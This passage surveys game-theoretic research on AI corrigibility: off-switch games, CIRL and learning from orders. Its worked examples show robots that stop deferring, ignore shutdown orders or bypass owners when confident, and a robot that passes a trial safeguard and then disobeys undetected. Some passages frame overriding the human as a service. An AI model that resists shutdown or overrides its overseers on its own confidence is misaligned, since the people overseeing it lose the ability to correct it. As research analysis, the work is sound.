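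The robot has made no mistake here. It stops deferring because it has become more reliable on this question than its owner. If its probabilities are accurate, grinding is good in 36 of every 37 such cases, so acting without asking is worth 9.19 on average and waiting is worth 8.70. If the owner never erred, waiting would be worth 9.73, and the robot would still defer after the same two observations. It would also keep asking the erring owner if it had learned nothing.

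The threshold depends on her error rate. If she errs equally often in both directions, the robot acts without asking once the odds that the action is good exceed the odds that she is right multiplied by the ratio of the possible harm to the possible benefit. In the grinder example, the odds that she is right are 9 to 1 and the harm is twice the benefit, so the threshold is 18 to 1. The robot also switches itself off without asking if the odds that the action is good fall below a second, lower threshold.

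| How often the owner errs | Robot switches itself off below | Robot acts without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.182 | 0.947 |
| 30% | 0.462 | 0.824 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The more reliable the owner is, the wider the range of confidence levels at which the robot waits for her decision. But if she sometimes stops good actions by mistake, there is some level of confidence at which the robot stops asking her. If she is wrong half the time, her answers carry no information and the range disappears.

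Agrawal and colleagues prove an exact version of this threshold for the model in Theorem 2, with a normal belief of mean μ and standard deviation σ and a noisily rational human with error parameter β. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 12 and β = 2, the right side is 36, well above the mean, so the robot waits. If it learns more and the mean stays at 4 but the standard deviation falls below 4, it stops waiting. The self-driving car with the toddler had a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and β = 10. Its standard deviation would have to be more than 14 for it to make sense to show the toddler the switch.

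A robot can also lose its incentive to defer by discarding its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot received 30 noisy comparisons from a human with randomly generated preferences. Given the same evidence, the robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of her utility function, but sometimes did when it kept an approximate probability distribution over the possible functions. The choice of approximation made relatively little difference. The result is a warning for designers because many machine-learning methods produce a best estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

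### Hearing an answer and having to obey it

Neth reconciles these results with the theorem that free information never has negative expected value by separating learning from deferring. An owner who is right 90% of the time still provides information, so a robot should want to hear her answer if it can then choose what to do. But deferring requires the robot to follow her answer even if it thinks she is wrong.

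Suppose the robot gives grinding a 0.8 chance of being good, and the owner, who sometimes errs, reaches for the switch. Taking her error rate into account, the robot lowers the probability to 0.31. Grinding now has an expected value of about −10.8, so the robot agrees with her decision. If it had started at 0.99, the probability would fall only to 0.92, and grinding would still have an expected value of 7.5. The robot would conclude that she had probably reached for the switch by mistake. At a starting probability of exactly 18/19, her decision would reduce the expected value of grinding to 0, leaving the robot indifferent between grinding and stopping.

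In the extreme case, the owner is always wrong. The robot learns as much from her answers as from those of an owner who is always right, because it can do the opposite of what she says, but deferring to her would be disastrous. A robot that values information therefore has a reason to keep listening to people, but not always a reason to leave them in control of the off switch.

Neth gives an example in which even a very low error rate makes asking the human worse than acting alone. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and believes its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice is perfectly reliable. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The corrected inequality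 gives the same threshold, since 0.9 × 45 × 0.012 is about equal to 0.1 × 5 × 0.988.

Neth doubts that it is feasible or useful to avoid the problem by making the robot certain that people never give misleading answers. A microphone may garble a "yes", and people sometimes lie about their preferences or deceive themselves. A robot with this certainty would also be bad at tasks that require an accurate model of human psychology, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. He therefore thinks people would be unlikely to use it for anything important.

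### The limits of the model

These calculations depend heavily on the robot's beliefs about human reliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* takes those beliefs as given and does not explain how the robot would acquire them. When the owner stops the grinder, the robot sees only that she pressed a switch, and it needs other evidence to tell whether she wants quiet or made a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues similarly object that the robot in this version of the game does not learn the human's preferences from her behaviour, although such learning was central to the Berkeley proposal.

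A robot that underestimates its owner's reliability can stop deferring too early. Suppose the robot believes that the owner errs 10% of the time, but she actually errs 1% of the time. If the probability that grinding is good is 0.97, the robot acts without asking and gets 9.1 on average. Asking would have averaged almost 9.6. The game has only one round, so the robot cannot discover its mistake later. Even with more rounds, a robot that never asks gets no answers it could use to correct its estimate.

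Replacing mistakes with an opposite goal also works only when there are two options. Suppose the owner can choose coffee, tea or shutdown, prefers them in that order, and might choose tea by mistake. A person maximising u would always choose coffee, and a person maximising −u would always choose shutdown, so a mixture of u and −u cannot represent this error. The model also assumes that she knows exactly what the action is worth to her, so it cannot represent cases where relevant facts are hidden from her.

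### Is overriding her a fault or a service?

In the model, a robot that overrides an erring human serves her well, because its payoff is hers and it bypasses her only when it expects the result to be better for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion and say that if a robot knows what a person wants and thinks she may act against it, the robot should take steps to prevent that. Few people would want the toddler to be able to stop the car in traffic. The robot also takes the stakes into account. If bad grinding were worth −2,000 instead of −20, it would keep asking the erring owner until the odds in favour of grinding reached 1,800 to 1.

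All of this depends on the robot's own probabilities, and people want an off switch partly because those probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the robot gives grinding a 0.99 chance of being good when the correct figure is 0.8. It acts without asking and averages 4, when waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time would have averaged 6.8. The robot cannot distinguish this case from one in which overriding her is right. The toddler example seems easy because adults outside the car have independent reasons to trust its driving. They may have no such reasons to trust an AI whose decisions they cannot check, and the robot's confidence does not provide any.

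The model also leaves out any value that the owner places on making the decision herself. If being bypassed makes her worse off by 1 unit, then at a probability of 0.99 acting without asking is worth 8.7 and waiting is worth 8.89, so the robot waits. At complete certainty the two are equal. A loss of more than 1 would therefore keep the robot from ever bypassing her in the grinder example. A robot that learns people's values could learn this one too, and some people may value having the final say enough to outweigh the harm from their own mistakes. But the robot would then defer because of something it had learned about her, and it could be wrong about that as well.

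## What changes when the human sees less, asking costs something, or the game repeats

The coffee drinker in the earlier examples sometimes pressed the wrong button, but she always knew what grinding was worth to her. Answering the robot did not lower her payoff, and the game ended after one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines what happens when asking the human lowers the payoff or the game continues. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a human who does not know everything the AI knows. In all these cases, the robot can stop deferring even to a person who never makes a mistake. This does not necessarily leave her worse off, because the robot still shares her payoff.

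### A robot with more rounds to play

In Freedman and Gleave's repeated game, the robot can choose among several actions over many rounds. It can also idle for a round, which earns nothing but leaves it running. When the robot proposes an action, the human can either allow it or order the robot to shut down, and the robot can ignore the order.

Their example lasts 100 rounds and has two actions: a, worth −1 to the human each time, and b, worth +1. The robot does not know these values. It proposes a in the first round, and she orders it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that a is bad. In a one-round game it would obey, because it would have nothing to gain by refusing. But here it can idle, propose b in the second round and, once she agrees, earn 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds. Obeying would earn 0. If b were also bad, she would reject it and the robot would have lost nothing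 by asking. The robot therefore ignores the order if it gives b any chance of being good.

Uncertainty now gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown, because by staying on it can learn more and use what it learns. In the example, the robot's disobedience leaves the human 99 units better off. She had only one way to say no, and the robot was right that she was rejecting only action a.

Freedman and Gleave fix the problem by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot running. A rational human who wants b instead will say "wait", and will order a shutdown only if nothing the robot could propose is worth doing. A robot that receives that order therefore has no reason to stay on.

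But the robot has no reason to shut down either, since idling also earns 0, and a very small chance of human error is enough to make it stay on. Suppose the robot thinks b is equally likely to be good or bad, and believes that when the human means "wait", she says "shut down" once in a thousand times. After a shutdown order, the probability that b is good is about 0.001. With 99 rounds left, that chance is worth about 0.1, and asking again doesn't reduce the payoff, so the robot stays on and asks. This would harm the human if she wanted the robot off for a reason that the payoffs leave out.

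### Questions that cost the owner something

Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes judging long plans than single actions. They suggest that the robot could ask about one small, simple action at a time. A commenter on their post doubted that small questions are safe, because someone who approves individual bits sent over an internet connection will not understand their consequences. One of the authors shared the concern and called the choice of scale an unsolved problem. The number of small questions also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

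If each question lowers the owner's payoff by c, the incentive to wait falls from Δ to Δ − c. In the grinder example with a perfectly reliable owner, Δ is 4 when the robot is 80% sure that grinding is good and 0.2 when it is 99% sure. Suppose answering lowers her payoff by 0.5 because the question interrupts her. The robot then asks only if it is between 5% and 97.5% sure, so it still asks at 80% but not at 99%. If the loss were above 6.67, it would never ask.

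The owner gains from this if the robot's probabilities are accurate. Over 100 mornings when the robot is 99% sure she doesn't want quiet, she loses 50 to interruptions if it always asks. If it never asks, it will grind on average once when she wants quiet, and she loses 20.

This works only if the robot counts the human's costs as its own. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, analyse a version with many steps. In one special case, every question has a cost for the human, whether or not she intervenes, and none for the AI. An AI with that payoff has no reason to ask her fewer questions.

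A robot that skips a question to save its owner trouble doesn't need to disable its off switch, and Freedman and Gleave point out that it would still shut down if its owner told it to. They leave open whether such a robot counts as corrigible. They add that a household robot would be practically useless if it asked permission before picking up each mug.

Freedman and Gleave describe some of this behaviour as near-corrigible: it breaks the strict definition of corrigibility but may still prevent the worst outcomes. The disobedient agents in their examples typically pause, wait for more information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal the human has just rejected. The robot in the 100-round game ignores the shutdown order but does drop action a. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and ask whether anyone can put a limit on the harm that a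 near-corrigible agent might do, but do not offer one. Their reassurance depends on the robot's trust in the human's judgement, because if the robot thought she was likely enough to be wrong about a, it would carry out a anyway.

### An AI that sees what the human cannot

Garber and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, published their analysis at the AAAI conference in 2025. In their game, chance first selects a state of the world, and the human and the AI each observe something about it. The AI then has the same three options as in the original game. The human reasons perfectly, and asking carries no penalty. A policy is a rule that assigns a move to each possible observation, and Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest average payoff.

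In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant has obtained code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
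|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. She then learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

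Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can infer from the question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, higher than for any other pair of policies. An assistant that wants exactly what she wants therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she never makes a mistake.

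Ideally, the code would run only when it works, for an average payoff of 2. She and the assistant cannot achieve this without talking. On version 1.0, she should agree to legacy code and refuse modern code, but if the assistant asks about both, she cannot tell which one she is approving.

She loses nothing from the assistant's behaviour in this example. If it always asked, she would get 0 instead of 3 from legacy code on version 1.0, and the same payoff in the other three cases. If she understood the arrangement, she would choose it in advance. But she gives up the chance to object to legacy code, which would matter if the payoffs in the table were wrong.

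*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a similar effect in a game that also has penalties for questions and human intervention. If the AI asks about its good proposals as well as its doubtful ones, the human can no longer infer anything from being asked. In some cases she would have let the proposal through anyway, so the extra questions only waste her time. In others she shuts down good proposals along with the bad ones.

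### More information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows, as in the original off-switch game. If the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows, the AI never needs to defer. Both results hold even if neither the human nor the AI knows the full state of the world.

It would be natural to conclude that a designer can make an AI defer more by telling the human more or the AI less. The paper gives a counterexample to each idea. The first is a variant of the file example, with three versions of the operating system, two types of code and six equally likely cases:

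| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, she does best to refuse versions 1.0 and 1.1 and agree to 2.0. The assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and to ask about type B code, which she refuses only if it is version 1.0. The code then runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the average rises to 1.33. If the assistant always asked, the best possible average with the same information would be 1.17.

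In the second counterexample, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a program. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant knows how many bugs there are. Fixing few, some or many bugs is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. An assistant that can distinguish all three levels asks unless there are many bugs, and the average payoff is 1.83. If it can only distinguish "few" from "more than a few", it asks only when there are few, and the average falls to 1.67.

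In this case the less informed assistant sometimes does harm. An expert with some bugs loses 1 from a fix she would have refused. But an expert with many bugs gains 2 from a fix she would also have refused, because experts refuse when they don't know how many bugs there are. Always asking would average only 1.5, so programmers as a group are better off with an assistant that sometimes overrides them.

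Garber and colleagues derive from a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya that extra information never lowers the best average payoff in these games. But it may change the best way to divide decisions, and the AI may then have to ask more or less often.

The result assumes that the human draws the right conclusions from being asked. This may be too much to expect, because the paper also proves that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who relies only on her own observations and ignores that the AI chose to ask her, and both counterexamples still hold in that case.

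More information can even harm such a human. In one example, the average payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she learns more, because she starts refusing a proposal that the AI would have made only when it was good. Garber and colleagues conclude that an AI could have an incentive to give her the less informative view. This would raise her payoff but let the AI decide how much she knows.

A more general concern about policies that maximise the shared payoff is that the payoff function may not represent everything the human cares about. If it doesn't, an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise the payoff may not be serving her. She is better off in these examples only if the payoffs in the tables accurately reflect what she wants.

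### Letting them talk first

Communication can solve the problem in the original file example. If the assistant can tell the user whether the code is legacy or modern, it can always defer to her, and the average payoff rises to the ideal 2. If she instead tells the assistant which version she has, the average payoff is also 2, but the assistant never needs to ask her. Because her payoff is the same either way, a designer who wants people to keep the final decision has to consider who informs whom.

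Letting an AI send more messages to the human can make it defer to her less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI may find itself in one of three situations, two of them rare. With no way to send messages, it always waits for the human, and the average payoff is 7.5. With two possible messages, it tells her which of the rare situations has occurred but acts without waiting in the common one, for an average of 9.75. With three messages, it can report any of the situations, so it always waits again, and the average is 10.25. The two rare situations can be made arbitrarily rare, so allowing two messages instead of none could turn an AI that always waits into one that almost never does.

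The numbers in this example need a small correction, because with two messages the paper's policy is only tied for best. The AI could also average 9.75 by always waiting, using one message for one of the rare situations and the other for the remaining two. The general claim still holds, because raising the smaller positive payoff in the common situation by half breaks the tie in favour of acting without asking and doesn't change what the AI does with no messages or three messages.

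Restricting what the human can say doesn't reliably help either. In another of the paper's games, the AI asks less often when she can no longer send it a message.

### Two agents and one off switch

In a paper presented at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS in 2026, Agrawal and colleagues return to a human who knows the values but sometimes errs, and add a second AI. In their example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it or ask the marketing manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are their values when run alone.

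Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other. Its beliefs are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0.48 for its own campaign and −0.48 for the other. The manager is noisily rational with β = 1. An agent on its own would ask her if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), which is 0.5 here. If the other agent had scrapped its campaign, each agent would therefore ask the manager.

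When both campaigns are possible, the only pure Nash equilibrium is for both agents to launch without asking. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of definite choices from which neither agent gains by deviating alone. Suppose the second agent launches. If the first also launches, the result changes from u₂ to 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, a difference of 0.4(u₁ − u₂). The first agent believes this difference has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean exceeds the threshold, which is now only 0.16, so the agent launches. It expects its campaign to take money from a bad one, and if it asked, the manager might mistakenly let the bad one have the whole budget. The second agent reasons the same way.

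Here the human is worse off when both agents launch than when both ask, even by the agents' own estimates. They expect payoffs of 0.39 and 0.40 if both ask, but −0.10 and 0.10 if both launch. By launching, each agent protects the firm against the other's campaign, but the human, who alone knows what both campaigns are worth, no longer gets to decide.

The result depends on how the values of the actions combine. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values, agents that would defer alone also defer together, because neither agent's action changes how much value the other's adds. They describe this case as a knife edge. The advertising example does not require a mean as close to the 0.5 threshold as 0.48. With the same budget split and mirror-image beliefs, launching both campaigns without asking is an equilibrium whenever the means are more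 than 0.3 from zero, although asking may be an equilibrium as well.

The failure also occurs only if the manager makes mistakes. If she always chose the best option, asking would never be worse than launching or scrapping, whatever the other agent did and however the values combined. The agents in this model choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether letting them talk or choose one after the other would make them more likely to ask.

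## How obedience changes as the robot learns a person's preferences

In most of the games so far, the robot starts with beliefs about its owner, and the game ends before it can learn much more. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues instead study a robot that learns from a long series of orders, and find that it obeys less as it learns more about its owner's preferences.

### A game of orders

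The paper's model is a "supervision POMDP". A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. Here the robot cannot see θ, the parameter that determines the human's preferences. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot hears the order before choosing which action to take.

Each action has features, which are numbers that measure properties such as how strong the coffee is or how much noise making it creates. θ contains a weight for each feature, and the action's value to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. She is noisily rational, so the probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(value/β). With only two options, this probability follows the same curve as in the off-switch game.

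Milli and colleagues then simplify the model so that the robot's actions never affect the situations it will face later. The robot hears the next order whatever it does, so it has no reason to experiment or to stay switched on in order to learn.

They compare two kinds of robot. One is blindly obedient and always carries out the order. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning: it estimates θ from all the orders so far, including the latest, and takes the action that is best according to that estimate. Two quantities describe how the second robot behaves:

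- Its obedience is the probability that it does what the human has just ordered.
- Its autonomy advantage is the average value of what it does minus the average value of what she ordered.

The paper uses the symbol Δ for the autonomy advantage, which is what the human gains when the robot makes its own choice. A high value is therefore a reason for the robot not to defer. In the off-switch game, Δ instead stands for the robot's incentive to wait.

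### Why a better-informed robot disobeys more

An obedient robot can never do better than the person giving the orders, so any autonomy advantage requires some disobedience. In the paper's first theorem, the best possible robot acts on the posterior mean of θ, the average of θ's possible values weighted by their probabilities. Its advantage is never negative because it receives the order before acting and can always follow it. The theorem assumes that the robot has the right prior and the right model of how the person gives orders.

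For example, suppose the owner prefers either coffee or tea, and the robot starts out thinking that both are equally likely. The right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. Every morning she orders a drink, and 80% of the time it is the right one. The robot does best to make whichever drink she has ordered more often, counting today's order, and to follow today's order if there is a tie. On odd-numbered mornings, when there can be no tie, the results are:

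| Morning | Robot follows the order | Average value to her | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 8.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 81% | 9.42 | 1.42 |
| 11 | 80% | 9.88 | 1.88 |
| In the long run | 80% | 10 | 2 |

The second theorem generalizes the last row. If the robot's estimate converges to the true θ, by whatever method, its advantage converges to the most that anyone could gain by correcting the human's mistakes, and its obedience converges to the share of her orders that are optimal. According to a third theorem, the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. If she never errs, each order rules out every value of θ that would make another action better, so the robot never has grounds to overrule her.

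The robot has more to gain when its owner is less reliable, but it learns her preferences more slowly. If she orders the right drink only 60% of the time, the advantage eventually reaches 4 instead of 2, but on the eleventh morning it is only 1.53, compared with 1.88 for the more reliable owner. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated humans with β set to 1, 2, 5 and 10.

The figure of 80% in the last row overstates the owner's control. By then, the robot makes coffee for a coffee drinker whatever she says, and it matches her orders 80% of the time only because she correctly orders coffee 80% of the time. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a stricter test for shutdown orders. They ask whether the agent would shut down if somebody set the instruction to "shut down", even if the human would not have given that instruction. By an equivalent test for drinks,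 the robot would obey an order for tea 0% of the time.

Carey and Everitt distinguish an agent that follows a person's informed instructions from one that knows what she wants without being told. The robot in the table moves from the first to the second, which is less secure if she changes her mind. The model assumes that her preference, θ, is fixed. After 100 mornings with a coffee drinker, the robot will have heard about 60 more orders for coffee than for tea. If she then comes to prefer tea, it will take about another 100 mornings for the tea orders to catch up and for the robot to make tea reliably.

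### Two ways of estimating what she wants

In complicated settings, calculating the posterior mean can take a great deal of computation. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the value of θ that makes the person's orders so far most probable, takes less. It ignores the prior, which makes a difference when the person has given few orders.

Suppose the robot's maker knows that 90% of customers prefer coffee. A new customer, who again asks for the drink they prefer 80% of the time, asks for tea. The odds that this customer prefers coffee fall from 9:1 to 9:4, so the Bayes-optimal robot, which uses the posterior mean, still makes coffee. The maximum-likelihood robot makes tea. Over all customers, the Bayes-optimal robot averages 9 on the first morning and the maximum-likelihood robot averages 8. If the customer asks for tea again the next day, the odds become 9:16 and both robots make tea.

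Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood robot is at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ. This robot obeys the first order whenever some value of θ would make the order optimal. The designer must put a large upper limit on the size of θ, because after a single order the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows. Neither the posterior mean nor the most probable value of θ under the posterior provides the same guarantee. The paper recommends the maximum-likelihood estimate partly because a robot using it gives people the benefit of the doubt at the start. In the example, this lowers the average on the first morning by 1, and the designer would be accepting that loss to protect against a mistaken prior.

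The paper's simulations use ten actions and ten features, with β = 2. The weights in θ are drawn from a standard normal distribution at the start of each run, and the features of every action are drawn the same way at each step. Over 100 steps, the maximum-likelihood robot gains more than an obedient one, and its advantage approaches the maximum. Its obedience falls until it follows only optimal orders.

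### A wrong idea of how reliable she is

The two robots also respond differently to a mistake about β. When the customer asks for tea, the Bayes-optimal robot makes coffee if it believes she orders the right drink 80% of the time. If it believes she does so 95% of the time, the odds that she wants coffee fall to 9 to 19, and it makes tea. The maximum-likelihood robot makes tea in both cases. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β can change the Bayes-optimal robot's action but never the maximum-likelihood robot's.

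β and θ affect the human's behaviour only through the ratio θ/β, so if the robot assumes a β that is twice too large, its estimate of every weight is also twice too large and its ranking of the actions stays the same. The proof assumes that a maximum exists without an upper limit on θ. No such maximum exists until the human has given orders that could not all be optimal under a single θ, and before then an upper limit on θ can let β influence the robot's choices.

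Later work extends the result to tasks where actions have lasting effects. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a robot with the wrong β can still learn to rank policies correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also finds that no error in β prevents this, but that errors about how much the person discounts the future or how the world responds to actions can. Neither kind of error can arise in the game of orders, where one step has no effect on the next.

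A more serious problem is that people's mistakes are often systematic, and no value of β describes systematic mistakes. Suppose a habit makes the owner order the wrong drink 60% of the time, so that obeying her is worth 4 on average. A robot that assumes her mistakes are random will conclude that she prefers the drink she orders more often. It will eventually make the wrong drink every morning, which is worth 0, so its autonomy advantage will be −4. Further orders will make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

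Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not noisily rational. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), people's biases harmed the robot's inferences far more when it treated them as noisily rational than when it knew about the biases. Adjusting β to fit the person is only a partial remedy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that this was useful in general but no better than using a default value for people with an optimism bias. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), however, proves that under certain assumptions a more accurate model of the person always leads to a more accurate estimate of what she wants, and it finds the same pattern in data from real people. This supports improving the models gradually, but it doesn't establish how accurate a model must be before the robot should start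 overruling people.

### Missing and superfluous features

The robot can also be wrong about what kinds of things matter to her. Suppose it describes drinks only by their caffeine content, and can make decaf, a half-strength coffee or an espresso. With only that feature, the robot can only infer that she wants as much caffeine as possible or as little as possible, so it never rates the half-strength coffee best. If she orders it because it is the only drink the machine makes quietly, the robot will refuse, even the first time. No amount of evidence will change this, because the machine's noise isn't in the robot's model. If the designer adds noise as a second feature, the model can explain the order, and a maximum-likelihood robot follows it.

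Milli and colleagues tested robots whose models had between 1 and 20 features, when the human cared about 10. Robots with too few features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with too many features were more obedient than a robot with the correct model, and still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

The geometry of the simulation explains much of this. With one feature, only two of the ten actions can be best, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least, so the maximum-likelihood robot follows about one in five first orders. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is best for some θ, so the robot always follows the first order. It keeps obeying as long as some θ makes all the orders so far optimal. Each additional feature makes such a θ easier to find, so the robot obeys for longer.

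The settings of the simulation also determine how well the robot does in the long run. The best of the ten actions is worth about 4.7 on average, and the orders of a human with β = 2 are worth a little over 3. A robot that lacks some of the features eventually weighs the others correctly relative to each other and ignores the rest:

| Features in the robot's model | Long-run average value |
|---|---|
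| 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 4.5 |
| 10 or more | 4.7 |

A robot that models six of the ten features eventually serves the person better than an obedient robot would, but one that models only four never does. The paper concludes that designers should prefer too many features to too few, and that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are much better.

Designers can only add features they have thought of. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, has since proposed a more general remedy. According to Rohin Shah's *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, the robot would start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complex ones when the simple ones explained people's behaviour badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but might take too much computation.

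The numbers in the table depend on assumptions that make a missing feature look fairly harmless. All ten features are equally important on average and vary independently, so leaving one out lowers the value by only about 5%. If the missing feature were whether anyone gets hurt, the robot could do far more damage. The simulated human also keeps giving orders in the same way however often the robot ignores them, whereas in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* she learns from the outcomes too. None of the simulated orders is an order to shut down. The simulations show that a missing feature can turn the autonomy advantage into a loss, which the paper calls "rebellion regret", but they don't show how often a real system would lack a feature that matters, or how large the loss would be.

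### A trial period, and an error it cannot detect

Because the robot may not know that its model is missing something, Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard called policy mixing. In its general form, the robot obeys blindly with some probability at each step and otherwise acts on its own estimate. If that probability falls to zero over time, the robot still eventually reaches the maximum advantage.

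In the version they test, the robot carries out every order during a trial period. To check its model, it estimates θ from each order alone, works out the best action for that estimate, and checks whether the human ordered that action. With a good model, the action and the order should nearly always match, because a maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that some θ could make optimal. (The paper says that "undominated" orders should be rare, but the argument requires dominated orders, those that no θ could make optimal, to be rare.) If the proportion of matches is close to one, the robot starts acting on its own estimate. Otherwise, it concludes that its model is wrong and obeys permanently.

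In the simulations, the trial lasted for ten orders. Robots that lacked features did better with the trial, and robots with complete models did equally well with or without it. A robot with one feature would match only about two orders in ten, so it would almost certainly fail and remain obedient. But a robot with nine of the ten features always passes, because every action is then best for some θ. This does little harm in the simulation, because the robot loses little by lacking the tenth feature. The robot would still pass if the missing feature mattered most.

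Carey constructs a case in which the robot passes the test perfectly and then does the wrong thing every time. At each step, the human can order a better or a worse version of an action, and always orders the better one. The robot's model treats the two versions as a single action, and when the robot decides for itself to take that action, it always takes the worse version.

Suppose the owner tells the robot every morning to turn the grinder off. The robot's model has one category, "reduce the noise", which covers both turning the grinder off and turning it down. During the trial, the robot follows her orders exactly and turns the grinder off. It records that she wanted less noise, as its model predicted. After ten perfect matches, it starts to act on its own estimate, decides to reduce the noise, and turns the grinder down. She tells it again to turn the grinder off, and the robot records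 another match.

If turning the grinder off is worth 1 to her and turning it down is worth −1, she loses 2 units every morning compared with obedience, and the total loss grows without limit. A longer trial would not help, because her orders would match the robot's expectations as perfectly after a thousand orders as after ten. Extra features would not help either if the model still gave both actions the same description. The test compares her orders with the robot's expectations after the robot has sorted both into its own categories, so a mistake in the categories affects both equally and produces no mismatch.

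Milli and colleagues offered the trial as a way to detect missing features, and Carey accepts that it would prevent some bad plans. He objects that a safeguard against one kind of error leaves the robot incorrigible with respect to the others, and the theorem that the robot's advantage is never negative does not apply once its posterior is wrong. In his other examples, the error is in the reward function. In this one, if shutting down is the better action, the robot can pass its trial and then ignore every order to shut down, while its records show that it is doing what she asked.

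## How an error in the reward model removes the incentive to shut down

The robot that turned the grinder down instead of off had grouped two different actions together. In the main games of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the error is instead in the reward function. Carey, an assistant research fellow at MIRI when the paper first came out, asks whether a robot that is uncertain about a person's values still obeys her order to shut down if its programmers made a mistake that the robot doesn't know about.

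### A sign error

Carey adds a shutdown action to the supervision POMDP, the game of orders that Milli and colleagues studied. The robot can take this action only in certain states, called button states. It doesn't know the parameter θ. It has a 90% chance of receiving the correct reward function and a 10% chance of receiving one with a sign error. Its prior over θ is correct, but it assigns zero probability to having the wrong reward function.

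The coffee example is a concrete case of these games. Suppose the robot can make instant coffee, which is worth 1 to its owner, or grind fresh beans. Let θ be 0 if she does not mind the noise of grinding and 1 if she hates it, with both equally likely. Grinding is worth 2 − 52θ to her, but the faulty function assigns it a value of 2 + 52θ. The robot assumes that she picks an order at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise orders what is best for her.

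| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant coffee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grinding, by the true function | 2 | −50 | −24 |
| Grinding, by the faulty function | 2 | 54 | 28 |

A robot with the right reward function does what the human says. If she orders grinding, the robot becomes nearly certain that θ is 0, and if she orders instant coffee, it becomes nearly certain that θ is 1. Her reward is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, an average of 1.5.

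The faulty robot grinds no matter what the human says. It is as uncertain as the working robot, because both reward functions give grinding two possible values that are 52 apart. But the faulty robot's values for grinding, 2 and 54, are both more than 1, so no value of θ would change its choice. Similarly, the robot in the off-switch game that thought an action was worth either 5 or 50 gained nothing by waiting.

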